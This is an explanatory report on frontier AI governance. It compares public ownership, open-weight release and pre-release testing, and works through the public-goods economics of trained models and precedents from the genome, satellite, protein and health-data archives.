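# Public ownership, open release and pre-release testing of frontier AI models

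## What do the three options decide?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached. "General-purpose" means that the same model can write software, summarise a contract or explain a chemical reaction, although its developer did not build it specifically for any of these tasks. A few private companies build most frontier models and decide who may use them, at what price and within what limits.

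Three proposals would change this arrangement. Under public ownership, a state or a public fund would own shares in a developer, the whole developer or a model. Open release would let anyone download models. Pre-release testing would have an independent party examine a model's dangerous capabilities, behaviour and safeguards before the model becomes available. Safeguards are the measures that make a model refuse harmful requests or that its host uses to block them.

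Each of the three options bears on a different decision, so a government does not have to choose only one. Following a single model makes the decisions easier to tell apart. Kimi K3.1 Pro is a convenient example because in the autumn of 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI first offered it on its own servers, then released it for public download within two weeks.

### From training to use

Kimi K3.1 Pro consists mostly of about 2.8 trillion numbers, called weights. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) explains that the weights determine how much each part of an input counts, and so how the model behaves. During training, a program sets these numbers automatically. It feeds the model text, compares the model's prediction of the next word with the actual next word, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve its predictions. After enough repetitions, the weights hold whatever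 the model has learned about grammar, chemistry or programming. For a modern model, this first stage of training takes thousands of specialised chips weeks or months, according to *If open source is to win, it must go public* (Tan, Vincent and colleagues, 2025).

A model fresh from this stage continues text and does little else reliably. Developers therefore give it further training, called post-training, on examples of good answers and on tasks with checkable results, and train it to turn down some requests. Fine-tuning is the wider term for any further training of an existing model on new data, whoever does it. According to the company's account in The Tribune's *Chinas Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Moonshot made K3.1 Pro by taking Kimi K3, its model of July 2026, and spending far more computing power on post-training. The score on Moonshot's internal test of long coding tasks rose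 from about 56% to 61%. An outsider who has the weights can also fine-tune them at very little cost, and Özcan and colleagues warn that this can undo the safeguards.

Training produces a file of numbers called weights. Kimi K3's file is 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). Tan and colleagues call weights on their own "inert", because they do nothing until someone loads them onto chips and runs the calculation for each request, which is called hosting. Hosting Kimi K3 takes a lot of hardware. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* gives two estimates. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, lists 64 or more AI chips, while the developers of vLLM, a program for running models, ask for at least eight of a very powerful recent type, and more for heavy traffic.

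Most people therefore use frontier models only by sending requests to somebody else's computers. When those computers are the developer's servers, this is called hosted access, and the developer can monitor, limit or end the use. Moonshot opened K3.1 Pro for hosted access on 23 October, at $2 for each million tokens (fragments of words) that a customer sends and $10 for each million that the model returns. It published the weights in early November, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Until then, customers could use the model but not download it.

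When Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July, demand exceeded its computing capacity and it stopped taking new subscriptions after three days, as Krywko (2026) reported in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. Once the company published the weights, other organisations could host the model on their own computers. Almost any cloud company can sell access to an open-weight model, and the competition pushes prices down. Hindustan Times' *America’s AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals* gives the example of DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, which charged $0.28 per million tokens for one of its models while the cheapest outside host charged $0.18.

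### Owning, holding and examining

Moonshot owns Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Alibaba and Tencent are among Moonshot's backers, as Business Standard's *China's Moonshot launches world's largest open AI model, nears US rivals* reports. An owner decides what to train a model for, what to charge, whether to publish the weights and on what terms. It still owns the model after publishing them. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 lets anyone run, copy, alter, fine-tune and sell the model free of charge, with two conditions for large businesses. A company that sells access to the model as a service needs a separate agreement if its group takes in more than $20 million in twelve months. A product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, has to display the model's name. K3.1 Pro comes with similar conditions. The licence for Kimi K2, a year earlier, contained only the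 clause about the name, according to Willison, so Moonshot had tightened its terms by the time it released K3. Public ownership would transfer these powers to a state or a public fund, but it wouldn't determine how the new owner used them.

Claude Fable 5.2 also has a private owner, the American company Anthropic, but its customers never receive a copy. Anthropic stores their prompts and the model's responses for 30 days by default to monitor for misuse, and it passes many questions about biology and cybersecurity to less capable models. Security teams and life scientists can apply for looser limits. Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, lists announcements that an earlier version, Fable 5, had become unavailable and that access was later restored. According to Business Standard, the US government forced the withdrawal over security concerns.

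Nobody could withdraw K3.1 Pro in the same way, because Moonshot can switch off its own servers but not the copies held elsewhere. The licence is a weak substitute for control over the servers. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that people in China used Meta's open-weight models for military purposes, which Meta's licence expressly forbade. Permission to hold a copy is also less useful to people who cannot run the model. According to Tom's Hardware, Mozilla concluded that this applies to most of those who hold Kimi K3.

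The remaining decision is who must examine a model before anyone outside gets it. Often the developer does so under its own rules. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sorts its models into capability tiers, which determine the controls that must be in place before the company develops a model further or deploys it. In September 2026 its model GPT-6 Astra reached the "Critical" tier for cybersecurity. OpenAI then delayed parts of the release by several weeks to build stronger protections and gave the most advanced cyber features to vetted users first, according to Rediff's *New AI Models From Tech Giants Raise Safety Concerns* (2026). Moonshot instead removed cybersecurity data from the training of K3.1 Pro. By its own measurement, the published model solves 81% of the problems in a difficult test of hacking skill, against 90.5% for a version without the restriction (Metro Libre). In each case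 the company chose the precaution and judged whether it was enough. No common standard obliges another developer to reach the same judgement, and Özcan and colleagues note that one company can freely publish a model of a kind that another considers too dangerous to release.

A state can take over part of this decision. In October 2026 China's Ministry of Commerce proposed that developers obtain government approval before they share frontier models abroad. In *Latest open artifacts (#25)*, Brand and Lambert (2026) thought the alarm about the proposal was overblown because the draft provides for automatic approval of open-source technologies. They also relay the view that its real target may be the sale of Chinese start-ups to foreign buyers. The proposal is a release gate, a rule that bars a model's release until a stated condition is met. A release gate need not involve testing the model,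 and a tester who finds a serious danger may have no power to stop the release. A policy for "independent testing" therefore has to specify who tests the model and what follows from the result.

### Four combinations

The decisions are separate, so almost any answer to one can be combined with any answer to the others. The table shows four cases, and its last column gives the latest point at which an examination could finish and still come first.

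| Case | Owner | Who may hold a copy | The test must come before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private hosted model (Claude Fable 5.2) | Anthropic | Anthropic and the hosting partners it chooses | the service opens to customers |
| Private open-weight model (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | Moonshot AI | Anyone, under the licence | the weights go online |
| State-funded fully open model (the Swiss national model) | A public consortium | Anyone, together with the data and training code | weights, data and code go online |
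| State-owned secret model (hypothetical) | A government | The agencies that the government selects | officials first use it |

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes the Swiss case, in which a public consortium trained a national model on public supercomputers and released all of it for anyone to use. The secret model also has a public owner or funder, but almost nobody can use it, so calling a model "public" does little to clarify who has access. Someone whose main worry is concentrated power may well prefer Kimi K3.1 Pro, despite its private owner, to a powerful model that only a government can use.

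Public funding, public ownership and public control also do not always go together. Tan and colleagues argue for public AI, meaning models, data or computing power that public bodies fund, provide and govern for general benefit. They describe four arrangements already in use: governments hire private laboratories, support networks of universities and civic groups, keep private companies under close state control, or provide AI services directly. The state has the most to run when it provides services directly, while a state that hires a private laboratory may end up with a contract but no model. Economists call something a public good if one person can use it without leaving less for others and nobody can easily be shut out from it. Publishing a frontier model is not enough to make it a public good in this sense, because running it still takes scarce chips.

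Testing fits all four rows, but its timing matters more in some than in others. If testers find a danger in a hosted model after launch, the developer can still restrict the model. With published weights, only a test before publication can keep the model out of circulation. The secret model is never released, so a law that requires tests "before release" would not cover it. The requirement would have to apply to training or internal use instead.

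### The range between closed and open

Developers have several options between keeping a model inside the company and making every component public. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) is the usual starting point for describing them. Irene Solaiman, then at Hugging Face, the website where developers publish most open models, looked at systems announced between 2018 and 2022 and sorted their release methods into six levels: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted, cloud-based or through a programming interface, downloadable, and fully open. More open releases make a system easier for outsiders to audit and study, but make misuse harder for its developer to control.

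For frontier models in 2026, five positions are enough: internal use, selected users, hosted access, downloadable weights, and everything published. This list shortens Solaiman's range by merging its two kinds of access through servers and treating staged release as movement between positions. It also gives selected users a separate position, whereas Solaiman treats "gated" or public access as an extra setting that a developer can apply to both hosted and downloadable systems.

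When a model is fully closed, people outside the developer may not even know it exists, and only the developer can study it. Under restricted access, only selected users can use the model, after a check. OpenAI offers its security model GPT-6 Cyber only to approved customers, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. With ordinary hosted access, anyone may sign up, but users mostly see only inputs and outputs. Some hosts also offer fine-tuning on their own servers, where they can monitor it. Downloadable weights let outsiders study the inside of the model, alter it and remove its filters, but they cannot rebuild it from scratch without the training code and data.

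People often blur this last distinction in everyday speech. People's Daily Online's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) calls Kimi K3.1 Pro "open-source" and explains that, for AI models, the term mainly means open weights. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition for software, requires more, including an account of the training data. Mozilla checked sixteen notable open releases in 2026 and found none that met this requirement. A release is open-weight if the developer publishes the weights, whatever else it holds back, and a model is fully open if its weights, training code and training data (or a full account of the data) are all public.

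Each position on the range describes a way of offering access, so one set of weights can have two positions at once. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) explains that Claude Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 with fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, and that Anthropic restricts it mainly to organisations that pass a verification programme. A model's position can also change. PYMNTS's *Meta Raises Its AI Game as Google Opens Gemini 4 Argon* reports that Google opened Gemini 4 Argon to the public in October 2026. A developer can reverse a step like that, but not the release of downloadable weights, and it does not always choose when the weights become available. Stability AI began with hosted access to its image generator, Stable Diffusion, in 2022, and the weights leaked twelve days later, according to Solaiman.

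Solaiman found that up to 2022 the more open language models were generally small, with fewer than six billion weights, while developers tended to keep the powerful ones closed. That pattern has not lasted, as K3.1 Pro is free to download and has more than 400 times as many weights as those small models.

At the beginning of December 2026, the leading closed models come from three American companies. According to TecAdmin's list, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, Google released three more Gemini 4 models between 10 and 18 November, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November. PYMNTS reports that Fable 5.2 ranked first on the independent Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, with 65 points. Chinese companies lead in open weights, and Moonshot, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba are among the best known. More than a dozen Chinese organisations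 publish strong models, and 63% of the new fine-tuned models on Hugging Face in September 2025 were based on a Chinese model, according to a Stanford count in The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025*. American companies also publish weights, though *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind the closed frontier and Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind. Companies that publish weights may also keep some models closed. Alibaba, whose Qwen family became the most downloaded on Hugging Face in 2025, did not release the weights of its new Qwen4-Max in November 2026.

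## Is a trained model a public good?

Alibaba could withhold Qwen4-Max because nobody outside the company had a copy. Economists call a good excludable if its provider can keep people from using it, and rival if one person's use leaves less for everyone else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* uses these two properties to sort goods into four types. Food is rival and excludable, so it is a private good. Fish stocks are rival, but nobody can easily keep other boats away from them. A film in a cinema with empty seats is a club good, because one more viewer takes nothing from the rest and the cinema can turn away people without tickets. National defence is neither rival nor excludable, so it is a public good. The classification doesn't depend on whether a company or a government provides the good.

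### The file and the chips

These labels fit a trained model only if the weights are considered separately from running them. Copying the weights costs almost nothing and doesn't make the original less useful, so the weights are non-rival. Running the model is rival, because every request takes up chip time and electricity that nobody else can then use. Moonshot ran into this limit when it launched Kimi K3. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same distinction, treating the idea of a steam engine as a public good and each actual engine as a private one.

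Whether the weights are excludable depends on who has copies and on the law. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 is like a fence around a field, which keeps out few determined trespassers and works mainly because courts will enforce the owner's right.

| Good | Rival? | Excludable? | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights on the developer's own servers | No | Yes | Club good |
| Published weights | No | Hardly, apart from licence terms | Close to a public good |
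| Chip time for running the model | Yes | Yes | Private good |

Tan and colleagues classify frontier models as a whole as "impure public goods" or club goods. They compare the models to a library whose books are free to everyone but whose catalogue is so large that readers have to hire a private guide to find anything. They also compare them to lighthouses. Nobody could charge a ship for seeing the light, but British ports could charge it for docking, and these dues paid for the lighthouse.

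An open-weight developer tries something similar when it gives away the weights and sells hosting. However, its users can buy hosting from a competitor that paid nothing to develop the model. The encyclopedia's example of a shopping centre fits this problem better than the lighthouse. The centre offers free parking and recovers the cost through the prices in its shops, until a rival without a car park opens next door and sells the same goods for less. Outside hosts did much the same to DeepSeek when they undercut its price for its own model. Moonshot's demand for a separate agreement with large hosts is an attempt to make them contribute to the cost of the model.

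Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Private or Public*, try to measure how public a model is. They call language models "quasi-public goods", score each one for non-rivalry, non-excludability and net benefit to outsiders, and average the three scores. Meta's Llama comes first with 0.767 and Alibaba's Qwen second with 0.633, ahead of Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT.

The index mixes up the weights with the hosted service. Zhang and Zhang score non-rivalry by the number of users and the limits on requests, so Qwen gets 0.30 and Claude 0.98, although anyone can copy Qwen's weights and outsiders cannot copy Claude's. Llama's weights are as easy to download as Qwen's, but Llama gets 1.00. If Qwen also got 1.00, its total would rise to 0.867, above Llama's. The gap between open and closed models is also partly built in, because one measure of benefit is Hugging Face downloads, which a closed model cannot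 have.

### What to build and what to charge

A baker has to find one customer who will cover the cost of each loaf. Because weights are non-rival, a single training run serves every user, and what it is worth to all of them counts together. Paul Samuelson's condition, which goes back to his work of 1954, is that a society should provide more of a public good up to the point where everyone's marginal benefit, added up, equals the marginal cost:

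MB₁ + MB₂ + … + MBₙ = MC

A person's marginal benefit (MB) is what a little more of the good is worth to that person, and the marginal cost (MC) is what that extra amount costs to produce. For a model, "a little more" could mean another $100 million of training. Suppose this makes each of 800 million uses worth 15 cents more. No single user would pay much for the improvement, but the total benefit is $120 million, so the extra training is worthwhile. If each use were worth only 10 cents more, the total benefit would be $80 million, and the money would be better spent elsewhere.

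When the only choice is whether to build something, it is worth building if the total benefit exceeds the total cost. In the encyclopedia's example, Bob and Sally each value a radio station at 100, and it costs 150, so together they should build it. But either would lose 50 by paying alone, and each does best if the other pays. Economists call this free riding, and many see it as a reason to fund public goods through taxes.

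A developer that keeps its weights private can prevent free riding by charging for access, but the price keeps some people out. Econlib's *Pure and Impure Public Goods* explains that excluding anyone from a pure public good is inefficient because, once the good exists, another user costs nothing. Each additional use of an AI model, however, costs money for chip time and power, so the efficient price is the cost of running it.

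In a hypothetical example, serving one unit of use costs $1. Users value 400 million units at $5 each and another 400 million at $2 each.

| Price | Units sold | Seller's earnings before training costs | Users' gain | Total benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 400 million | $1.6 billion | $0 | $1.6 billion |
| $2 | 800 million | $0.8 billion | $1.2 billion | $2.0 billion |
| $1 | 800 million | $0 | $2.0 billion | $2.0 billion |

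A seller that charges everyone the same price will choose $5, because that earns the most. The uses worth $2 then do not happen, although each would cost only $1 to serve, and $0.4 billion of possible benefit is lost.

Now suppose training costs $1.8 billion. A private company that charges everyone the same price could not recover this at any price, so it would not build the model. Yet at a price of $1, the total benefit is $2 billion, $0.2 billion more than the training cost. A state could pay for the training out of taxes, as governments have paid for genome and satellite data. It could then either publish the weights and let hosts compete the price down to about $1, or run the model itself and charge $1.

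Even if a model's weights are free, there is reason to charge for running it, because at a price of zero people would spend a dollar's worth of chip time on requests worth ten cents to them. Tan and colleagues claim that open source alone will not provide public goods in AI and that governments must fund the running of models as well as their training. But the public-goods argument supports funding only the training. Chip time is a private good, which markets can usually supply, and competing hosts already push its price down. Subsidised hosting needs some other justification, such as helping people who cannot afford even $1. Tan and colleagues offer a better one, which is that hosts rarely share what they learn from users' requests and corrections, so open models improve less through use than closed ones. That information is non-rival, so there is a good public-goods case for pooling it.

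Misuse or the economic cost of taxation could erase the $0.2 billion surplus. If free provision brings more than $0.2 billion of expected harm from misuse, the state should not train the model for that purpose. The threshold is higher for a model that a company already sells at $5, because nobody can recover the training cost. Opening that model would gain $0.4 billion, so it would be a mistake only if the added harm exceeded that amount. Taxes also discourage some work and investment. If raising a dollar costs the economy more than about $1.11, then raising $1.8 billion costs more than the $2 billion of benefit.

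A real government would not know the figures of $5 and $2 either. If people's taxes depend on how much they say they value a good, they have a reason to understate that value. Sales of hosted access give a government some evidence about what paying customers will spend, but little about the people the price keeps out.

### Incentives, obsolescence and harm

Free provision may discourage companies from investing. Suppose training in the example costs $1.5 billion. A company that charges $5 can repay its investors and keep $0.1 billion. If a government then forces it to publish the weights, other hosts drive the price towards $1 and the company loses nearly everything it spent. The next company will not take the risk. I find no good reply to this objection where private investors paid for the model. The objection is much weaker for a model that a state commissions and pays for in advance, because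 the builder does not depend on later sales.

A public model good enough to be widely used will take customers from private ones. Vincent, Bau and colleagues (2023) warn in *An Alternative to Regulation* that public AI risks irrelevance unless it is at least competitive with private services.

Some companies publish weights voluntarily. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) describes one possible reason, using the example of a customer who adapts Alibaba's open model Qwen3-32B and pays Alibaba's cloud service to run it. Openness lowers the customer's cost of adapting the model, and Alibaba sells the hosting. The example illustrates a mathematical model and does not measure how often the strategy pays. The strategy can also stop paying. Tan and colleagues cite a report that Meta would end the Llama family with Llama 4 and turn towards closed models.

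Zhang and Zhang see the same retreat in OpenAI's history. On their index, its models fell from 0.86 for GPT-2 in 2019 to 0.37 for GPT-4 in 2023, and they conclude that companies close their models as their market position strengthens. But their table also shows training costs rising from about $50,000 to $100 million over the same period, which would have forced even a company with no market power to start charging.

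Models also lose value quickly. Moonshot replaced Kimi K3 as its best model after about three months. If a better model took away half of each group's uses in the pricing example, the total benefit would fall to $1 billion, below the $1.8 billion training cost. The knowledge of how to train and adapt models lasts longer. In *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, tools and know-how carry over to the next family of models, while the small add-ons that fit a particular model to a task need retraining. Fast depreciation is therefore a reason to publish methods, code and data along with the weights.

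It also complicates the proposals of the Public AI Network (2024), an advocacy group that wants public AI to consist of "permanent public goods", available free or at cost. No single model will stay at the frontier for long, so permanence means repeatedly paying to train new ones. "At cost" could mean that fees cover only the cost of running the model, in which case taxes or donors have to cover the training. If fees have to cover both, no single price works in the example.

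Charging different prices would solve that problem. A seller that could charge $5 for the more valuable uses and $2 for the others would earn $2 billion, repay the training cost and exclude nobody. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini already do a rough version of this by combining free tiers with paid features. The efficiency case for public funding weakens as companies get better at it. But a seller has to tell its customers apart and prevent resale, which it cannot do once the weights are public. In the example, the seller also keeps the entire gain. The Public AI Network would let public providers charge different prices too, with subsidies for disadvantaged groups and prices that vary with the level of capability.

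The network also argues that large models tend towards natural monopoly, where one supplier can serve the whole market more cheaply than several. High training costs and low copying costs support this argument, but several suppliers still compete in both closed and open-weight models.

Non-rivalry also applies to harmful uses, since a thousand attackers can use the same weights without interfering with each other. Zhang and Zhang leave this out of their main theoretical result, a proof that companies always exclude more people than is good for society. They compare a company's interest with the effects on others that the company ignores. Exclusion raises prices and reduces the spread of knowledge, but it may also prevent misuse. In their equations, harm grows with use and market share and falls with spending on safety, but openness does not directly add to it. Without that last assumption,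 the proof works only if the benefits of openness exceed the misuse it adds, which is the point in dispute.

The efficiency argument supports a low price, and publishing the weights is only one way to provide it. A state that fears misuse could instead keep the weights on its own servers, offer access at $1 and block dangerous requests. This would secure almost all of the $2 billion in the example, though not the further benefits of letting outsiders study and alter the weights. Vincent and colleagues accept that public AI needs some way to limit misuse and that full transparency is not always desirable.

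### What collective authorship justifies

Many supporters of public AI argue from fairness instead. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, the American senator Bernie Sanders says that companies made AI out of humanity's books, songs, journalism, code and conversations, so the wealth must benefit humanity. His bill would move half the stock of the largest American AI companies into a public fund. The Public AI Network adds that decades of public research produced the algorithms. This fairness argument would apply even if every company charged the efficient price.

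Supporters of public ownership are right that no company could have trained a language model without text that other people wrote. But engineers and novelists also depend on inherited knowledge, and societies usually collect ordinary taxes from them rather than claim half of their businesses. Supporters have to explain why AI is different. They could point to the scale of the copying, or argue that the models compete with the people whose work was used to train them.

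Sanders compares collective knowledge to oil, which paid for Norway's public fund of more than $2 trillion. The comparison fails on rivalry, because the public no longer has a barrel of oil once a company sells it, but a book is still available after a model has trained on it. The public may still lose shared knowledge indirectly. According to the Public AI Network, writers and other creators are restricting access to their work in response to AI companies' scraping. Tan and colleagues add that programmers who use private coding tools hand over corrections and methods that might once have gone into open projects. If less knowledge is shared as a result, a charge on the companies is easier to defend.

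A share of the income is the most natural conclusion, because people who supply an input can reasonably ask for part of the proceeds. But the argument gives no way to weigh the text against the chips, engineers and investors' money that also went into the models, so it cannot justify the figure of one half. It also gives no reason for an American fund to pay only Americans, when the writers live all over the world.

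The argument is weaker as a reason to give the public a vote in company decisions. A farmer who supplies a bakery with wheat does not get a seat on its board. Sanders wants the government to have voting shares and equal representation on company boards. Elsewhere in his article he gives a better reason for this, which is that AI will affect everyone's life and could have catastrophic consequences. That reason would apply equally to a model trained entirely on machine-written text. It also leaves open whether the public should get its say through shares or legislation.

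Access suits a worldwide group of contributors better than a national dividend does, at least if the weights are public. But contributors who cannot run the model or do not want it get nothing. The Public AI Network also defends access by arguing that some capabilities are essential for taking part in public life. This argument is based on need, so it also covers people who have never written anything online.

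The argument for paying particular authors is separate. Sanders writes that companies used creative work without permission or compensation, which he describes as theft. If a company has wronged a novelist, it owes her money, and an equal payment to every citizen would give her no more than someone who has never published anything. But calculating what each author is owed would be difficult. Vincent and colleagues listed attribution, which means tracing a model's output to particular training data, among the methods that researchers still had to develop.

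A public share of the income can also conflict with wide access. In the pricing example, a fund that owned half the company would be entitled to half of the $1.6 billion the company earns, before training costs, at a price of $5. At a price of $1, everyone who values the model at more than its running cost could use it, but the fund would receive nothing. A government that takes its share as income therefore has a financial interest in keeping the price high.

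## What happened when scientific data were made public?

Governments and charities have paid for large collections of scientific data and provided copies free of charge, so there is some evidence of what free access does. Economists have studied the effects most closely for gene sequences and satellite images. Protein structures show how public data can be used to train an AI model, and medical records show what happens when access comes with conditions.

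### Gene sequences

The Human Genome Project started in 1990 and cost roughly $3 billion, mostly from the US government and the Wellcome Trust, a British charity. Biomedical researchers normally kept their data to themselves for as long as they could, a participant recalls in UC Santa Cruz Genomics Institute's *The broken promise that undermines human genome research*. The project's American funders first gave laboratories six months to release their data. At a meeting in Bermuda in February 1996, the project's scientists and funders agreed to publish every assembled stretch of more than one or two thousand DNA letters automatically, ideally within a day. HUGO's *Summary of Principles Agreed at the First International Strategy Meeting* (1996) lists American, British, German, Japanese and European bodies among those who endorsed these Bermuda Principles. The American genome institute NHGRI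 made the 24-hour limit a rule for its large sequencing laboratories in April 1997.

*Sharing Data to Build a Medical InformationOmmons* (Cook-Deegan, Ankeny and Maxson Jones, 2017) traces the idea to biologists who studied nematode worms. Daily release was also practical, because it helped the laboratories check each other's work and coordinate.

Anyone could use the public project's data, including a competitor. The American company Celera set out in 1998 to sequence the genome first and sell access to it, and it used the public data in its own assembly. Other companies had to pay for Celera's data and negotiate a licence for any product based on them. Academics could see the data but not pass them on. Celera's terms no longer mattered for a gene once the public project had also sequenced it, which took up to two years.

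The economist Heidi Williams used this overlap to measure the effect of Celera's terms. Some genes were public from the start, others spent up to two years under Celera's terms, and all were freely available by 2003. In *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (2013), Williams counted later papers that linked each gene to a disease or trait and checked whether a diagnostic test for it had reached the market. She compared Celera's genes with public ones of a similar date and also followed individual genes as they became public. Celera's terms reduced later research and product development by about 20 to 30%, and the effect continued after the restrictions ended.

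The public laboratories may have sequenced the most promising genes first, which would make Celera's genes look worse than they should. Following the same gene over time deals with much of this problem, because a gene doesn't become medically more important when its licence ends. The total loss to science is harder to estimate. Researchers who disliked Celera's terms could work on a public gene instead, so part of the gap may be research that moved to other genes rather than research that never happened. Williams also measured only the effect of Celera's restrictions, which leaves out the effect of competition from the company. That competition led the public project to speed up its schedule, so some genes probably became public sooner.

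Other kinds of exclusive right may do less damage. In a later study with Bhaven Sampat, Williams found that patents on genes had, on average, no measurable effect on follow-on research. One possible reason is that patent applicants have to disclose their inventions, while Celera restricted access to its data.

A model on its developer's servers is more like Celera's database than like a patent. But a gene has a single correct sequence, so the public project could reproduce exactly what Celera was selling. A public laboratory could not reproduce Claude Fable 5.2 and could only train a different model that does similar things. Gene sequences also stay useful for decades, whereas most models would leave the frontier before two years of exclusivity ended.

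### Satellite images

The US government has photographed the Earth's land surface from its Landsat satellites since 1972, and for most of that time it charged for the images. In its best year, 2001, the US Geological Survey sold about 25,000 of them at around $600 each. In 2008 it made the archive free to everyone, and within about a year users had downloaded more than a million images. *Benefits of the free and open Landsat data policy* describes rapid growth in scientific and practical uses and credits the policy with encouraging similar ones abroad, including for Europe's Copernicus satellites.

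Download counts overstate the benefit of free Landsat images, because people download images they would not have bought. Geography Realm's *What are the Benefits of Landsat’s Current Free and Open Policy?* reports an estimate that the images were worth $1.7 billion to American users in 2011 and $400 million to users elsewhere. That estimate is based on what users said they would pay, which may be more than they would actually pay.

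There is better evidence on research. In *Improving data access democratizes and diversifies science*, Nagaraj, Shears and de Vaan (2020) matched about 24,000 publications that used Landsat, by more than 34,000 authors, to almost 3,000 places. Clouds and gaps in coverage had left some places with far fewer usable images than others. Lower prices should make little difference where few usable images exist, so the poorly covered places serve as a comparison group.

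Better access to the images increased the number and quality of papers. The gains were larger for scientists in developing countries and at lower-ranked institutions, and newcomers often studied neglected regions close to home. However, the images became cheaper at the same time as limits on sharing them were eased, so the study cannot separate the effects of the two changes.

Abhishek Nagaraj also used the gaps in satellite coverage to study gold exploration. Satellite images show faults and mineral colours at the surface, which help geologists decide where to drill. *The Private Impact of Public Maps* (Nagaraj, 2015) compared regions that the satellites had mapped with regions they had missed because of technical failures or cloud. The comparison is fairly convincing because neither cause was related to how much gold was in the ground. Mapping nearly doubled the rate at which companies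 reported significant discoveries. A later version, *The Private Impact of Public Data*, reports that the share of new entrants in the market rose from about 10% to 25%. Nagaraj found that the benefits were greatest where local institutions were strong.

Nagaraj's gold study, which supporters of open data often cite, measured what happened after a public programme produced images that exploration companies had to buy. Its result therefore supports public funding of models better than it supports giving them away. Companies might also have made some of the extra discoveries later without the images.

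Published weights might help small companies in a similar way, though probably less, because an ordinary computer can open a Landsat image but cannot run Kimi K3.

### Protein structures

Biologists founded the Protein Data Bank in 1971 as a shared archive of the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Public agencies in the United States, Europe and Japan pay for the archive, and public grants paid for much of the laboratory work, which could take months or years for a single structure. Journals and funders gradually made deposit a condition of publication or funding. Anyone may download the whole archive for any purpose, including commercial use.

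Google DeepMind used roughly 170,000 publicly available protein structures to train AlphaFold 2, a model that predicts a protein's shape from its chemical sequence. In 2020 DeepMind entered the model in a competition to predict structures that laboratories had determined but not yet published. Many of AlphaFold's predictions were about as accurate as the experiments. DeepMind released the code and weights in 2021, and by 2022 a free public database held more than 200 million predicted structures.

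The archive's terms did not require DeepMind to do this. When it announced AlphaFold 3 in May 2024, it offered only limited, non-commercial use on its own servers. Academics complained, and six months later they could apply for the weights. Free public data can therefore be used to build closed models as well as open ones.

Public data also allows others to build alternatives to a closed model. Academic groups used the same archive to train open equivalents of both AlphaFold versions, called OpenFold and Boltz. A company of Google's size could probably have paid for the data, but a university group might not have been able to. There is no expensive protein archive to compare with this one, so nobody can say how much AlphaFold depended on free access and how much on the data existing at all.

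AlphaFold is more like a frontier model than the other products of free data described here, because it is a trained model. But it does only one job, and its training data are unusual. Biologists checked the structures, stored them in a common format and knew that others would reuse them. Most people whose writing was used to train language models did not knowingly offer it for reuse.

### Health data with conditions attached

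The Bermuda rule suited a reference genome assembled from a few donors, but not a database that links the DNA of thousands of people to their illnesses. Most genomic data from research now sit in controlled databases, according to *Human Genome Project*, a page from the ICO, Britain's privacy regulator. In 2008 researchers showed that anyone who had a person's DNA profile could tell whether that person had taken part in a study, even from its pooled statistics. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) then moved such statistics out of the open part of dbGaP, its database linking genes to traits and diseases.

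Three systems show how controlled access works.

| System | Who approves a project | Where the analysis happens | Sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| dbGaP (United States) | NIH committees | Researchers' own secure systems or a cloud service | Loss of access |
| UK Biobank | The charity's own staff and access committee | Mostly its own online platform since 2024 | Bans on researchers and institutions |
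| European Health Data Space | A public body in each country | Secure environments that only anonymous results may leave | Withdrawal of the permit, exclusion for up to five years, fines |

To get data from dbGaP, a researcher describes the planned project, the researcher's institution signs the application, and a committee checks the plan against what the volunteers agreed to. Once approved, the researcher may download the data, and the NIH then relies on the researcher to follow the plan. Cleveland State University dismissed a tenured professor in 2022 after he had used dbGaP data for research on race and intelligence that the NIH had not approved. He already had permission to hold the data, so the misuse did not require a leak.

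The European Health Data Space is a European Union law that came into force in March 2025. Researchers and companies will apply to a national body for a permit to use health records, including for training AI. The law bans some uses, such as setting insurance premiums or targeting advertisements. Most of the rules on research apply only from March 2029, so there are no results to judge yet.

UK Biobank, which is funded by British public bodies and medical charities, recruited 500,000 volunteers between 2006 and 2010. Since 2012 approved researchers worldwide have been able to use the volunteers' genetic, medical and lifestyle data, without names or addresses. UK Biobank's *Oversight Committee Report* (2026) describes how access works. An institution must show a track record of health research, and staff check each researcher's background. Applicants explain their project, which must concern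 health and serve the public interest. The institution then signs a contract, usually for three years, that forbids it to pass on the data and requires it to delete them when the contract ends. Researchers file annual reports, publish their findings and return their results to UK Biobank for others to use.

Researchers on more than 4,000 projects downloaded the data to their own computers before UK Biobank moved most work to its platform in 2024. The platform blocked downloads of the original files, but researchers still needed to export their results, and nobody checked whether those files contained individual people's records. UK Biobank said it followed the Five Safes, a British framework for safe data, projects, people, settings and outputs. For outputs, it reviewed researchers' publications, not the files that left the platform. It was planning an automatic check for 2027 and estimated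 that a manual one would need more than 80 full-time staff. In March 2026, *Annex 4 UK Biobank*, by the medical privacy campaign group medConfidential, criticised the apparent lack of output checks.

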